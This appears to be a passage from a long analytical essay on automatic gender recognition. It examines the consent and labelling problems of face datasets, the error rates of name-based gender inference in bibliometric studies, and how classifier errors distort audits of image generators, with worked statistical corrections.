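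The team could not easily have recalled the data either. One researcher who had obtained it as a doctoral student later gave it to his own students. The few recipients who answered Keyes and Austin said that Ricanek had never asked them to delete their copies. Some had also published papers with pictures from the videos, with people's "before" and "after" faces side by side.

The university's ethics board had no record of the project because the university did not think it needed review. *Autobiography of an Audit* (Keyes, Austin and Zimmer, 2020), an earlier report on the same work, warns against assuming that research at public universities is more ethical or easier to inspect. The people in the public videos were not anonymous. Keyes and Austin worked from links almost ten years old and still found names, email addresses or other accounts in 17 cases. They wrote to seven people to tell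 them about the dataset, and none replied.

### What "before" and "after" assume

Consent would not have solved every problem with this dataset. Keyes and Austin also object that it fixes people in "pre" and "post" identities that are defined mainly by medical treatment and that those people may no longer hold.

The start of hormone treatment is a sensible dividing line for a study of how hormones alter a face, but it is a poor guide to anyone's gender. Suppose a trans man lives as a man for five years before he takes testosterone. He would say he is a man in every picture from those years, but the dataset would place them all in the "before" half. If he never took testosterone, he could not be in the dataset at all. A developer who labelled the "before" pictures female and the "after" pictures male would train software as if hormones changed a person's gender.

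The name "Transgender Dataset" is similarly misleading because it suggests that the people in it represent trans people in general, when they represent only those who took hormones, filmed the results and published them. The million frames do not make the sample any broader. They average more than 26,000 per person, and more pictures of the same person would add little about anyone else.

### Asking the people in the pictures

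Other dataset makers have recruited people and asked them their gender. One of the best-known examples is Casual Conversations, which Facebook, now Meta, released in 2021. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which contains 45,186 videos of 3,011 adults chatting about various topics. The participants were paid actors in five American cities who had agreed to let their likeness be used to improve AI.

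Participants stated their age and gender, while eight annotators judged their skin type. The gender categories were "Male", "Female", "Other" and "N/A". Only 0.1 per cent, or about three people, chose "Other". "N/A" covers people who preferred not to say and answers the researchers removed while cleaning the data, so readers cannot tell from it how many people declined to choose. Hazirbas and colleagues call their own categories too simple to capture the diversity of genders.

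Sony's research division went further with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in 2025. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* describes it as 10,318 photographs from 81 jurisdictions, with self-reported personal attributes. The 1,981 people pictured signed a consent form that warned them of risks such as deepfakes (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Sony required its contractors to pay participants at least their local minimum wage.

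Participants can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. Sony then publishes a new version without their pictures and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. Ricanek's team had no such system. Withdrawal still cannot undo publications or software already based on the data.

Sony spent about $308,500 on collecting the images and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to roughly $380 per person, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Downloading videos from YouTube costs almost nothing, which helps explain why researchers do it.

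FHIBE's public labels record pronouns, not gender. A person's pronouns don't always indicate their gender, since a non-binary person may use "she" and a woman may use "they". Participants could also answer "Prefer not to say". Hutiri and Hoag describe the dataset as roughly balanced on pronouns, but don't give the share of people who use pronouns other than "she" or "he".

Any such share would probably be too low. Disclosing one's pronouns is risky in some countries, and Hutiri and Hoag point out that participants could protect themselves by choosing a category that was acceptable where they lived. A non-binary person might therefore have chosen "he". Sony takes the answers at face value because it has no way to check them. Self-declared labels in general record only what people are willing to tell a particular organisation.

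An answer can also be lost when researchers count the responses. According to the companion *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025), also by Hutiri and Hoag, Sony wanted a diverse group of annotators to mark up the photographs. When it counted them, it added half a person to the "she" group and half to the "he" group for each annotator who had chosen neither pronoun or both. This affected only the count of annotators, not the labels of the people pictured. But a researcher who counted the people pictured in the same way would end up with two groups again, despite having asked an open question.

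Sony's terms forbid users to infer the gender of anyone in FHIBE, or to evaluate biometric categorisation tools, which sort people by their physical features. Researchers can still use FHIBE to test whether software finds the faces of people who use "she" as reliably as those of people who use "he". These restrictions follow Keyes's advice to stop assigning gender from appearance, but they also prevent researchers from using one of the most carefully collected sets of faces to measure how often commercial AGR gets people's gender wrong.

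### Recording only how someone looks

Some dataset makers keep observers' labels but describe them more accurately. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) contrasts the self-declared labels in Casual Conversations with those in Open Images MIAP, which adds labels for fairness research to part of the OpenImages collection. MIAP's annotators recorded perceived gender presentation as "predominantly masculine", "predominantly feminine" or "unknown". Nobody asked the people in the pictures, so they did not agree to the labels and were not paid for supplying them. The labels also cannot be used to count how many of these people would call themselves something other than a man or a woman.

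Annotators use "unknown" when they cannot tell, so it is not a third gender category. They might label a woman photographed from behind "unknown", but they would probably label a non-binary person with a beard "predominantly masculine".

These categories make clear what the annotator was judging, unlike CelebA's unexplained "Male" label. But a researcher can still download the labels, rename the columns "female" and "male", and treat them as self-declared gender.

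### What three people can and cannot show

Asking people their gender only partly solves the problem if very few of them give a particular answer. Hazirbas and colleagues tested age-estimation software on two videos of each participant. About three participants chose "Other", so that group had about six videos. One program, LMTCNN, scored 100 per cent on those videos and 42.3 per cent overall.

A confidence interval shows how little this result means. If the program's true success rate for such people is p, the chance of six correct answers in a row is p⁶. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5 per cent:

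p⁶ = 0.025, so p = 0.54

The interval runs from 54 to 100 per cent. Even this is too narrow, because it treats the six videos as independent. If the program estimates someone's age correctly in one video, it will probably do so in the other. Counting three people instead of six videos gives

p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.29

and an interval from 29 to 100 per cent, which includes the program's score for everyone. There is no good evidence here that it estimates the ages of people in the "Other" group better or worse than anyone else's.

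More videos of the same three people would not help much. To estimate a success rate of about 70 per cent to within five percentage points, a researcher needs roughly

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 323 people

If one participant in a thousand chooses "Other", finding about 323 of them would mean recruiting about 323,000 people. Deliberately recruiting people from the small group is far cheaper, but their share of the dataset then can't be used to estimate their share of the population. Recruiting this way also creates a list of people whom someone may want to find, so Sony's rules on consent and withdrawal matter more.

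A tiny group can even distort the results for everyone else. Hazirbas and colleagues also tested three gender classifiers and reported much lower precision on darker skin. These are the figures for the best classifier, LightFace, in the version of April 2021, with an adjusted score for some groups:

| Group | Reported precision (%) | Multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin type I (lightest) | 55.7 | |
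| Skin types II to IV | 61.1 to 62.4 | |
| Skin type V | 41.9 | 62.9 |
| Skin type VI (darkest) | 41.7 | 62.5 |
| Ages 18 to 30 | 44.3 | 66.5 |
| Ages 31 to 45 | 45.4 | 68.1 |
| Ages 46 to 85 | 59.9 | |
| Everyone | 44.1 | 66.2 |

The score for everyone is lower than the score for each of the three age groups, so it can't be an ordinary average of them.

The method of averaging may explain this. Precision is the share of a classifier's answers in a category that are correct. Suppose that the researchers calculated it for each gender category and then took the mean. LightFace never answers "Other", so it would score zero in that category wherever a group included someone who had chosen it. With 62 per cent precision for both women and men, the mean would be

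(62 + 62 + 0) / 3 = 41 per cent

A group without any such person would have only two categories, and the mean would stay at 62. Multiplying the low scores by 1.5 reverses the effect and removes the drop on darker skin. The other two classifiers show the same pattern.

This is an inference from the published figures, but it fits them closely. If it is correct, about three people, some of whom had darker skin, produced what looked like a racial bias in gender classification. The inference doesn't cast doubt on *Gender Shades*, where everyone had one of two labels and the error rates came from simple counts. As with the hashtag test, researchers should report the unavoidable zeros separately.

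### Letting people correct the answer

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose correcting labels while the software is in use. They start from everyday conversation, where a person can object to the wrong pronoun and the speaker can apologise and change it. They argue that companies already use AGR widely, so it is worth making less harmful, but they neither defend it nor call for a ban.

In the scheme called Fairness through Feedback, a neural network guesses the user's gender from a picture of their face and displays the guess. The user can leave a box blank to accept it or type "man", "woman" or "non-binary" to replace it. The program keeps its guess if the user does nothing for five seconds or types a word that is not on its list. A person who enters "agender" therefore gets back the label they were trying to correct, unless the developer has added that option.

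Quaresmini and Zanotti trained the network on faces labelled male or female, because they found no publicly available dataset that included non-binary people. Its accuracy for non-binary people therefore starts at zero. Users can choose to contribute their photographs and corrections as training data, and Quaresmini and Zanotti expect the accuracy to rise as more non-binary people do so.

That hope is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can infer gender from facial features. If non-binary people have no common appearance, more photographs will not help the network recognise them. If the contributors share a hairstyle, the network may learn to associate it with being non-binary and misclassify other people who wear it.

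They also describe how useful such a system would be over time:

U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

Here U is usefulness, A is accuracy, and L is how incomplete the list of labels has become as people adopt new words for gender. If the list goes out of date faster than accuracy improves, usefulness falls. Quaresmini and Zanotti have not measured either quantity, and the steady rise in accuracy is an assumption.

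They would allow automatic gender recognition (AGR) only where its result does not decide who gets a service or an advantage. A clothing website could use it to choose which section to show first, but a ticket machine could not use it to give women a discount, because a mistake might deny the discount to a trans woman. The restriction also removes the incentive for dishonest corrections, since a man would gain nothing by telling the website he was a woman.

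Quaresmini and Zanotti themselves raise the obvious objection that if the user has the last word, the system could simply ask. They concede that feedback makes AGR slower and less automatic, and reply that they value fairness above efficiency. That justifies adding feedback to AGR, but not using AGR instead of a question. If the guess takes time t and the user's response takes t₁, the whole process takes t + t₁, while a form with the same three options would take about t₁ and would not need a photograph. The guess might save some users a tap, but it is hard to see what else it adds. Their practical argument, that corrections could help build more inclusive datasets, applies equally to a form that invites people to contribute a picture.

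The scheme gives people much of what Keyes wanted, because a user's answer overrides the software's and nobody can dispute it. It does less about consent, because the software still assigns a gender before asking. A trans man may have to read that he is a woman before he can correct it. Quaresmini and Zanotti accept that a correction does not undo the first mistake, and that it may be unjust to make marginalised people do the correcting.

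A more serious problem is that users accept a gender label by doing nothing for five seconds, although they have to agree actively before the system can reuse their photographs. Some may not notice the question, and others may not want to answer while somebody is looking at the screen. If the software misclassified 29.5 per cent of trans men, the average rate in the 2019 test, and a fifth of those men did not respond in time, about 6 per cent of trans men would leave with the wrong label. The figure would be 20 per cent for non-binary people, whom the software always misclassifies at first.

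The system would store these labels as confirmed. If some of the same users had agreed to share their data, the system's mistakes would become training examples that looked like self-declared gender. A developer could avoid this by storing no label when the user says nothing. This would follow Keyes's principle much better, but every stored label would then come from the user's answer, and the system's guess would be little more than a suggestion on the screen.

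### More categories, different questions

Several of these projects include categories other than "male" and "female". Keyes, May and Carrell (2021) caution in *You Keep Using That Word* that adding categories does not by itself settle what gender means in a study.

The extra options in these datasets record different things. "Other" in Casual Conversations is a self-description, "unknown" in MIAP means an observer could not decide, and "Prefer not to say" in FHIBE means a person declined to disclose their pronouns. A researcher who merged the three into a single "non-binary" group would be including cis women who were facing away from the camera and cis men who wanted to keep their pronouns private. The merged group would be larger and its confidence intervals narrower, but the results would not describe any particular group of people.

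A list of categories becomes useful once researchers have decided which fact they need to collect. In a drug trial, for example, they may need to know which hormones participants take, and a participant could answer "non-binary" without revealing that.

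## Inferring gender from names in studies of scientists

Researchers who count the women in a scientific field often have only the authors' names on publications, so they use software that assigns each author a gender based on first name. Like gender recognition from faces or voices, this method raises questions about what a label records and how anyone could check it.

In *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?*, Kwiek (2026) followed 465,707 scientists who appeared on annual lists of the most-cited 2 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and compared how high women and men ranked and how long they stayed on the lists. Kwiek assigned gender from first name and country using genderize.io, an online service.

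### From a name to a label

Such services look up a name in a large set of records that give each person's gender. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, explain the method with the name Leslie. If 77 per cent of the Leslies in the records are women, the software gives every new Leslie a 77 per cent chance of being a woman. The country matters because Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. Kwiek supplied the country where each scientist worked, so an Italian man called Andrea at an American university could be classified as a woman.

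The probability the software gives for a name describes the people in its records, who may differ from the people in the study. Women make up 83 per cent of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender but 33 per cent of its section on mathematical sociology. A Leslie in the first section is more likely to be a woman than a Leslie in the second, but the software returns 77 per cent for both.

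A threshold turns the probability into a label. At 0.5, the software labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about 23 per cent of them. At 0.90, it leaves them all unclassified. Kwiek chose 0.90, which gave 347,193 scientists a label (74.55 per cent), and 20.74 per cent of these were women. The rest were spread unevenly:

| Group | Unclassified (%) |
|---|---|
| Working in China | 64.3 |
| Working in South Korea | 51.5 |
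| Working in the United States | 18.1 |
| Working in Japan | 15.5 |
| Enabling and strategic technologies | 41.6 |
| Clinical medicine | 18.3 |
| Visual and performing arts | 6.4 |
| On the list in one year only | 30.0 |
| On the list in all six years | 17.2 |

Chinese names often stop indicating gender when they are written in the Latin alphabet. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of a masculine and a feminine name that have different Chinese characters but both become "Zhang Wei". Scientists working in China make up 10.4 per cent of Kwiek's list but only 5.0 per cent of those with a gender label.

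If all the unclassified scientists were men, women would be 15.5 per cent of the whole list, and if all were women, 40.9 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but 20.74 per cent is right only if the share of women among the unclassified is about the same as among the rest. Kwiek does not treat the unclassified scientists as a random group, and repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds. At a threshold of 0.99, the share of women was almost unchanged at 20.94 per cent, which suggests that the borderline names made little difference. The repeated analysis gives no information about the 118,514 people who had no label at any of these thresholds.

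A stricter threshold can also increase the number of people without a correct label. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three services on 11,999 marathon finishers who had stated their gender. For one service, NamSor, accepting only answers with at least 90 per cent confidence cut the error rate among classified runners from 4.8 to 1.1 per cent. But the share of all runners who were misclassified or unclassified rose from 4.8 to 21.7 per cent.

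### What the errors do to a count

Suppose first that the software labels everyone. Let s be the true share of women, a the true positive rate for women and b the true positive rate for men. Then

recorded share = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

The first term is the women whom the software gets right, and the second is the men whom it mistakes for women. If 30 per cent of a country's scientists are women, and the software correctly classifies 90 per cent of the women and 98 per cent of the men, the recorded share is

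0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 28.4 per cent

In another country, women are also 30 per cent of scientists, but the software identifies only 70 per cent of their names as female and labels the rest male. The recorded share of women is then 22.4 per cent. Someone comparing the two countries might attribute the six-point gap to childcare or hiring, when it comes from the software misclassifying names.

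The errors can make women look scarcer or more common than they are, depending on their share of the field. In the marathon test, genderize.io correctly classified 90.7 per cent of women and 94.2 per cent of men when it also had their nationality. Excluding the few runners it could not classify, the rates are 91.3 and 94.8 per cent. At these rates, a field that is half women would be recorded as 48.2 per cent women, and a field with 10 per cent women would be recorded as having 13.8 per cent, because there are so many men to mistake for women. The two kinds of error cancel only when women are about 37 per cent of the field. As with the selection rates discussed earlier, the errors make a real gap between two groups look smaller than it is.

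A researcher who knows both rates can reverse the formula, as in the earlier correction of An and Weber's Twitter figure:

true share = (recorded share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

For the second country this gives (0.224 − 0.02) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.30, which is correct. But the rates have to come from the population under study. If the researcher uses the first country's 90 per cent instead of 70, the answer is 23.2 per cent, and most of the error remains. If a and b add up to one, the labels carry no information about gender and no correction is possible.

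Kwiek's own check shows how easily the wrong rates can mislead. A reviewer who could not see genderize.io's answers looked up 300 of the scientists on institutional and professional websites. Among those who had passed the 0.90 threshold and whose gender the reviewer could establish, the software had correctly labelled 97.7 per cent of the women and 84.9 per cent of the men. With these rates, the formula turns 20.74 per cent into

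(0.2074 − 0.1513) / (0.9773 + 0.8487 − 1) = 6.8 per cent

Kwiek does not make this estimate, and it is not credible, because the sample was designed to find errors and its true positive rates do not apply to the whole list. The sample contained about as many people labelled female as male, although the full list has almost four times as many labelled male. It also included extra names from countries where the software does badly.

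The same check found that 82.7 per cent of the people labelled female were women, as were 1.9 per cent of those labelled male. These figures do not depend on how many people with each label the reviewer examined, and they give

0.2074 × 0.827 + 0.7926 × 0.019 = 18.7 per cent

Even this is probably too low, because the extra difficult names are still in the sample. It also covers only the scientists who received a label.

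To recover the true share of women, a researcher must also know how often women and men go unclassified. If the software in the second country had left the unrecognised 30 per cent of women unlabelled instead of labelling them male, the recorded share would have been 24.6 per cent.

### Who is misclassified

Lockhart and colleagues obtained such rates by surveying people and comparing their answers with the labels from four programs. They emailed 139,882 addresses of authors in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 people (14 per cent) took part. They concentrated on genderize.io, the most popular program, using a threshold of 0.5 and excluding the names it could not classify.

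It was wrong about 4.6 per cent of people overall, and 3.5 times as often about women as about men. It misgendered 43 per cent of Chinese women and 13 per cent of Chinese men. The differences between groups persisted when Lockhart and colleagues raised the threshold to 99 per cent.

Like the face services, genderize.io was wrong about every non-binary person. It misgendered 57 per cent of trans people, and 92 per cent of those it misgendered were also non-binary. For trans men the error rate was 8 per cent, much lower than the average of 29.5 per cent in the 2019 test of face software. This may be because a trans man can choose a man's name more easily than he can change his face. But the survey included fewer than a hundred trans people in this comparison, so the rate for trans men is only a rough estimate.

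Error rates also varied with characteristics that have no obvious connection with names. Among cis people, the software misgendered those with disabilities 60 per cent more often than those without. A researcher who corrects the total for a whole field can therefore still be wrong when comparing groups within it.

### Language models that decline to answer

A language model has seen names from many more cultures than a register of American babies contains, so it might do better. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested this on 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters. They knew how many women and men had each name from records of about 30 million company shareholders, and they deliberately included many ambiguous names. These are the results for two models and genderize.io:

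| Tool | Names labelled (%) | Labels matching the name's majority gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| genderize.io | 79.3 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4 | 87.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2 | 85.1 |

The models look more accurate partly because they skipped the difficult names. On the 735 names that both Claude Haiku and genderize.io labelled, each matched the majority gender 85.4 per cent of the time. Gemini was still more accurate than genderize.io on the names they both labelled, at 87.7 per cent compared with 80.9 per cent.

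Newer models may recognise more names, but no model using only the name can be right about more than 79.7 per cent of the people with these names, on average. That is the accuracy of always choosing the majority gender for each name.

In a second test, on 300 mostly Western political scientists, every tool was right about at least 97 per cent of the people it labelled. A research assistant had assigned the reference labels from public profiles, so the test measured agreement with perceived gender.

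Letting a model answer "unknown" when it is unsure can distort a study. Pipal and colleagues showed this for race, using North Carolina voters who had stated their race. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Claude Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years, mostly because it disproportionately answered "unknown" for older Black voters. A single table of error rates for each race cannot correct this, because the voters it left out differ from others of the same race. Kwiek's study could have a similar problem, because it measures how long women and men stay on the list, and scientists who stayed for only one year were more likely to be unclassified.

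### Whether totals are enough

Researchers who infer gender from names mostly agree that asking people their gender would be better. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, call self-identification the best method but say it is not feasible for large studies of historical data. Gök and Macmillan (2026), in *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, say the same about their study of 535,456 researchers at British universities. They excluded the 11 per cent whose gender NamSor inferred with a probability below 0.66, and published only aggregate figures for each subject at each university. The case for this approach is that publishing only totals spares people from seeing a wrong label attached to their own name, that surveys are costly and few people answer them, and that without the totals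 nobody could tell whether women's share of a field is growing.

This is a reasonable case for a rough count where most names indicate a gender. Publishing only totals protects individuals from some of the harms Keyes describes, except in very small groups. The smallest community in Gök and Macmillan's dataset has one member, and if the software classified that person, the community's share of women reveals their label.

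Totals can also affect people when others act on them. Some scientists now add a statement to their papers giving the estimated share of women among the authors they cite. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 papers that had such a statement with 432 similar papers that did not. Women's names made up 30.8 per cent of the names cited in the first group and 23.8 per cent in the second. The share of men's names was about the same in both, while names that the software could not classify were 8.6 percentage points less common in the first group. Papers with a statement also cited fewer authors with Chinese, Japanese and Arab names.

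Scientists who write these statements may differ from others in what they read, and nobody knows how many of the unclassifiable names belonged to women. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which people chose scholars for an advertising campaign. In the first, with 750 Americans, some participants learned what percentage of their choices were women before they made a last choice. Learning this raised the share who picked a Western woman from 10.8 to 21.1 per cent. The share who picked an Eastern woman rose from 8.2 to 10.8 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, even among participants from China and South Korea. Wang and colleagues conclude that people overlook women whose names do not reveal their gender in English. This is the most likely explanation, but the experiments compared Western with Eastern names, which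 may differ in other ways.

Strauss, Borges and colleagues (2020), a group of mostly non-binary planetary scientists, reject inferring gender from names altogether. They write in *Nonbinary Systems* that studies of their field leave non-binary people "either misclassified into a binary gender, or considered uncategorizable and discarded". Some researchers say there are too few non-binary scientists for statistical analysis. Strauss and colleagues reply that there are dozens in space science, and that statistical significance should not decide who counts. They cite three workforce surveys in which between 0.5 and 1.1 per cent of respondents were non-binary or chose a similar option. The figure was 13 per cent at a 2020 conference, but that includes only people who answered a feedback form.

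The defence of totals does not resolve this problem. If 1 per cent of the scientists on Kwiek's list were non-binary, that would be about 4,700 people. Classifying them all as "female" or "male" would change the recorded share of women by one percentage point at most, so a reader would not notice. The correction formula cannot recover their number either, because one recorded share is not enough to calculate both how many people are women and how many are non-binary.

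Lockhart and colleagues would allow totals if researchers check them with a survey of the same population. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) goes further and argues that results without an analysis of self-reported data "should not be taken seriously". Such a check costs much less than asking everyone. To estimate a true positive rate of about 90 per cent for women to within three percentage points, a researcher needs answers from roughly

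1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² = 384 women

If 30 per cent of the field are women and 14 per cent of people reply, this takes about 9,100 emails. A study of many countries would need a separate sample wherever naming customs differ.

A low response rate is also less of a problem for this check than for a survey that counts women. If women reply more readily than men, the count will be too high, but the share of women whose names the software recognises will still be right unless women with recognisable names are more or less likely to reply than other women.

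The survey can also cover genders that the software cannot assign, as Strauss and colleagues want. They insist that answering be voluntary and warn that in a field as small as theirs, demographic details alone can identify someone. Publishing a table of non-binary scientists by university and subject could therefore expose the people it was meant to include.

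## Counting men and women among generated faces

Researchers who infer gender from names can check the software by surveying some of the people it classified. Researchers who audit image generators, programs that turn a written prompt into a picture, cannot do this because the people in the pictures do not exist. Many of these audits use AGR to measure, for example, whether women make up a smaller share of generated surgeons than of real ones.

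### A typical audit

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators. They generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, using five gender-neutral wordings such as "a photo of a surgeon". They then used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, to label each image "Man" or "Woman", and compared the share of women with US labour statistics. DeepFace labelled 76.4 per cent of the images as men. It labelled 17 per cent of the teachers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women, compared with 74 per cent in the labour statistics.

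The benchmark is sometimes uncertain too. About 29 per cent of American janitors are women, but 89 per cent of maids and housekeepers are, so the figure for "cleaner" depends on which job the word refers to. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46 per cent. By DeepFace's count, only 8 to 20 per cent of the cleaners the generators drew were women, which is too few by any of these benchmarks.

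Gupta and Brown acknowledge that DeepFace was trained mainly on real photographs and might make mistakes on generated ones. One of them therefore checked 50 of the pictures and agreed with DeepFace's labels for 48. They argue that only errors of "an implausible magnitude" could explain their main results.

### What counts as a correct label

A generated face has no self-declared gender and no sex assigned at birth. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) write in *Stable Bias* that such fictive humans "have no inherent gender or ethnicity". An auditor can check a gender label only against how the face looks to people or against the wording of the prompt.

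The two standards can conflict. Suppose the prompt specifies an angry woman and most viewers take the generated face for a man. If the software labels the face male, the label is wrong by the prompt and right by perceived gender. An auditor who uses the prompt will attribute the error to the classifier, and one who uses perceived gender will attribute it to the generator.

Keyes's objection that automatic gender recognition overrides what people know about themselves does not apply to generated faces, because they don't belong to real people. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, separate whether such software gives valid measurements from whether it is legitimate. They call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they consider all gender prediction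 illegitimate to some degree. Classifying generated faces, however, cannot misgender anyone, and the only gender to measure is perceived gender. It can still reinforce the idea that gender shows in a face. The remaining question is whether the classifiers measure perceived gender well enough.

### Happy and unhappy women

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested three classifiers on 26,400 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. Each prompt named a race and a gender, and most also named a trait, as in "front photo of a happy Black woman". They cropped the pictures to the face before running the classifiers. These are the percentages of women's faces from version 2.1 that two of the classifiers labelled female:

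| Trait in the prompt | InsightFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 84.8 | 68.7 |
| Unhappy | 28.5 | 11.3 |
| Intelligent | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Unintelligent | 32.8 | 18.5 |

The third classifier, FairFace, did much better. It labelled 91.3 per cent of the unhappy women in these pictures female, its lowest rate for women. The classifiers did better on men's faces. DeepFace and FairFace labelled at least 98.5 per cent of them male whatever the trait, while InsightFace's rate varied between 72.5 and 98.8 per cent. InsightFace did especially badly on Black women, labelling only 9.5 per cent of the unhappy ones female.

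Some of the published averages should be read with caution. For prompts without a trait, the paper reports an average of 80.9 per cent for InsightFace on images of women from version 2.1, but its rates for Asian, Black and white women (90.0, 39.5 and 57.0) average 62.2. An error like this would not explain a difference as large as the one between happy and unhappy faces.

The pictures may explain the difference. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew unhappy people with exaggerated frowns. Version 3.5 also made them look older and less groomed, and often showed the women without make-up. The software in the NIST test likewise did worse on older women.

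Doh and colleagues counted a label as correct when it matched the gender word in the prompt, so they assumed that the generator had drawn what they asked for. By contrast, when FairFace labelled 24 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures for the prompt "a female police officer" as male, Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, concluded that the generator had partly ignored the prompt.

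Comparing the classifiers makes classifier error the likelier explanation. FairFace labelled 91.3 per cent of the "unhappy women" female and DeepFace 11.3 per cent, so they disagreed about at least 80 per cent of the pictures. FairFace had no access to the prompts, yet its labels matched them for nearly all the women and men. The pictures of women and men must therefore have differed visibly, in ways that DeepFace mostly missed. However, Doh and colleagues do not report checking whether human viewers would also have seen women.

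### A bias made by the instrument

Errors like these are especially harmful in an audit of traits, because they vary with the trait that the auditor wants to study. Imagine a generator that draws women half the time, whether the prompt asks for a happy person or an unhappy one. If InsightFace misses women at the rates in the table and classifies every man correctly, the auditor will record

happy: 0.5 × 84.8 = 42 per cent women

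unhappy: 0.5 × 28.5 = 14 per cent women

and may report that the generator associates unhappiness with men. The generator has no such bias. DeepFace would give 34 and 6 per cent.

InsightFace misclassifies some men as female, which would raise both counts. The false gap could be from 15 to 41 points, depending on the classifier's accuracy on happy and unhappy men, which could be anywhere from 72.5 to 98.8 per cent. With FairFace, the gap would be about 4 points at most.

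*New Job, New Gender?* (2024) reports that when generators edited pictures of people, words such as "rude" and "grumpy" tended to turn women into men, while "friendly" and "patient" did the reverse. The generators may have done this, but a classifier that mistakes frowning women for men would produce the same pattern. Such a finding therefore requires testing the classifier on rude and grumpy faces.

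The results also bear on Gupta and Brown's audit, which used DeepFace. On women's faces that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew without any trait in the prompt, DeepFace was right only 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent for men. Gupta and Brown found 22.7 per cent women in their pictures from a version of the same generator. If DeepFace made errors at those rates, the true share would be

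(22.7 − 0.4) / (51.1 − 0.4) = 44 per cent

and the shortage of women relative to the labour statistics would shrink from 28 points to about 6. An error of that size is therefore not implausible in itself.

Their check by eye is evidence that it did not happen, because at those rates the reviewer should have disagreed with DeepFace on about 11 of the 50 pictures, but disagreed on only two. The prompts and cropping were different, which may have made the women easier to recognise. But the audit covered 80 combinations of occupation and generator, so the check averaged less than one picture for each and cannot show whether DeepFace misses more women in hard hats than in nurses' uniforms.

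Comparisons between generators have the same weakness. DeepFace recognised 76.5 per cent of the women that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew when the prompt named no trait. If versions 2.1 and 3.5 both drew women half the time, DeepFace would record about 26 per cent women for 2.1 and 38 per cent for 3.5. That 12-point difference is larger than the 7-point improvement that Gupta and Brown report between 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, which is closely related to 3.5.

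### FairFace and 56,000 faces

The FairFace classifier, which has two outputs for gender, is named after its training set of 108,501 Flickr photographs, chosen to balance racial groups and labelled by race, gender and age. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used it to audit eight generators, four Western and four Chinese. They chose it partly because it had done well in the comparison by Doh and colleagues. (Two researchers worked on both studies.) For the audit, the team generated 1,000 faces per generator for each of six emotions and for a neutral prompt, and used UN population figures as one benchmark.

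With the neutral prompt, the share of women ranged from 3 per cent for one generator to 95 per cent for another. On average, FairFace classified 58 per cent of the neutral faces as male, compared with 74 per cent of the sad ones and 80 per cent of the surprised ones. The male share was even higher for angry and disgusted faces.

Wei and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97 per cent for FairFace on photographs of real people. This does not rule out the problem in the example above, because a classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and badly on generated images of sad women. So they tested FairFace on another 4,000 generated faces for each emotion, with the gender written into the prompt. It correctly classified between 97 and 100 per cent of the women and nearly all the men. Missing 3 per cent of the women would raise the recorded male share by little more than one point, so it cannot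 explain the rise of 16 points with sadness.

This is the right kind of check, and it makes their main result hard to dismiss as classifier error. It is not quite complete, because the test faces may have been easier to classify than the ones in the audit. A generator told to draw "a sad woman" may add long hair or make-up that it would leave out when drawing "a sad person" who happens to look like a woman.

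The audit also replaced pictures in which the software could not detect a face. FairFace cannot label gender in such pictures. The software found no face in 29 per cent of one generator's fearful pictures, and across the generators this was usually because people were covering their faces with their hands. If the generators draw women in that pose more often than men, replacing the pictures lowers the count of women.

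### Asking people to look

The most direct way to measure perceived gender is to ask observers. Naik and Nushi paid three online workers to label each picture in the main part of their audit, which covered the generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They accepted a label if at least two workers agreed. Otherwise they marked the picture "unclear" and left it out.

An auditor learns more by keeping ambiguous pictures in the results. If viewers see 30 women and 50 men in 100 pictures and cannot decide about the rest, leaving out the undecided pictures gives a share of 37.5 per cent women and hides that a fifth of the faces were ambiguous. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) likewise used a model to infer gender and kept only the generated faces for which it returned "yes" or "no".

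The trait may also influence human raters. Wei and colleagues cite psychological research in which people associated anger more with men and sadness more with women. If the audit is meant to measure perceived gender, this influence is not an error, but the raters should resemble the generator's audience.

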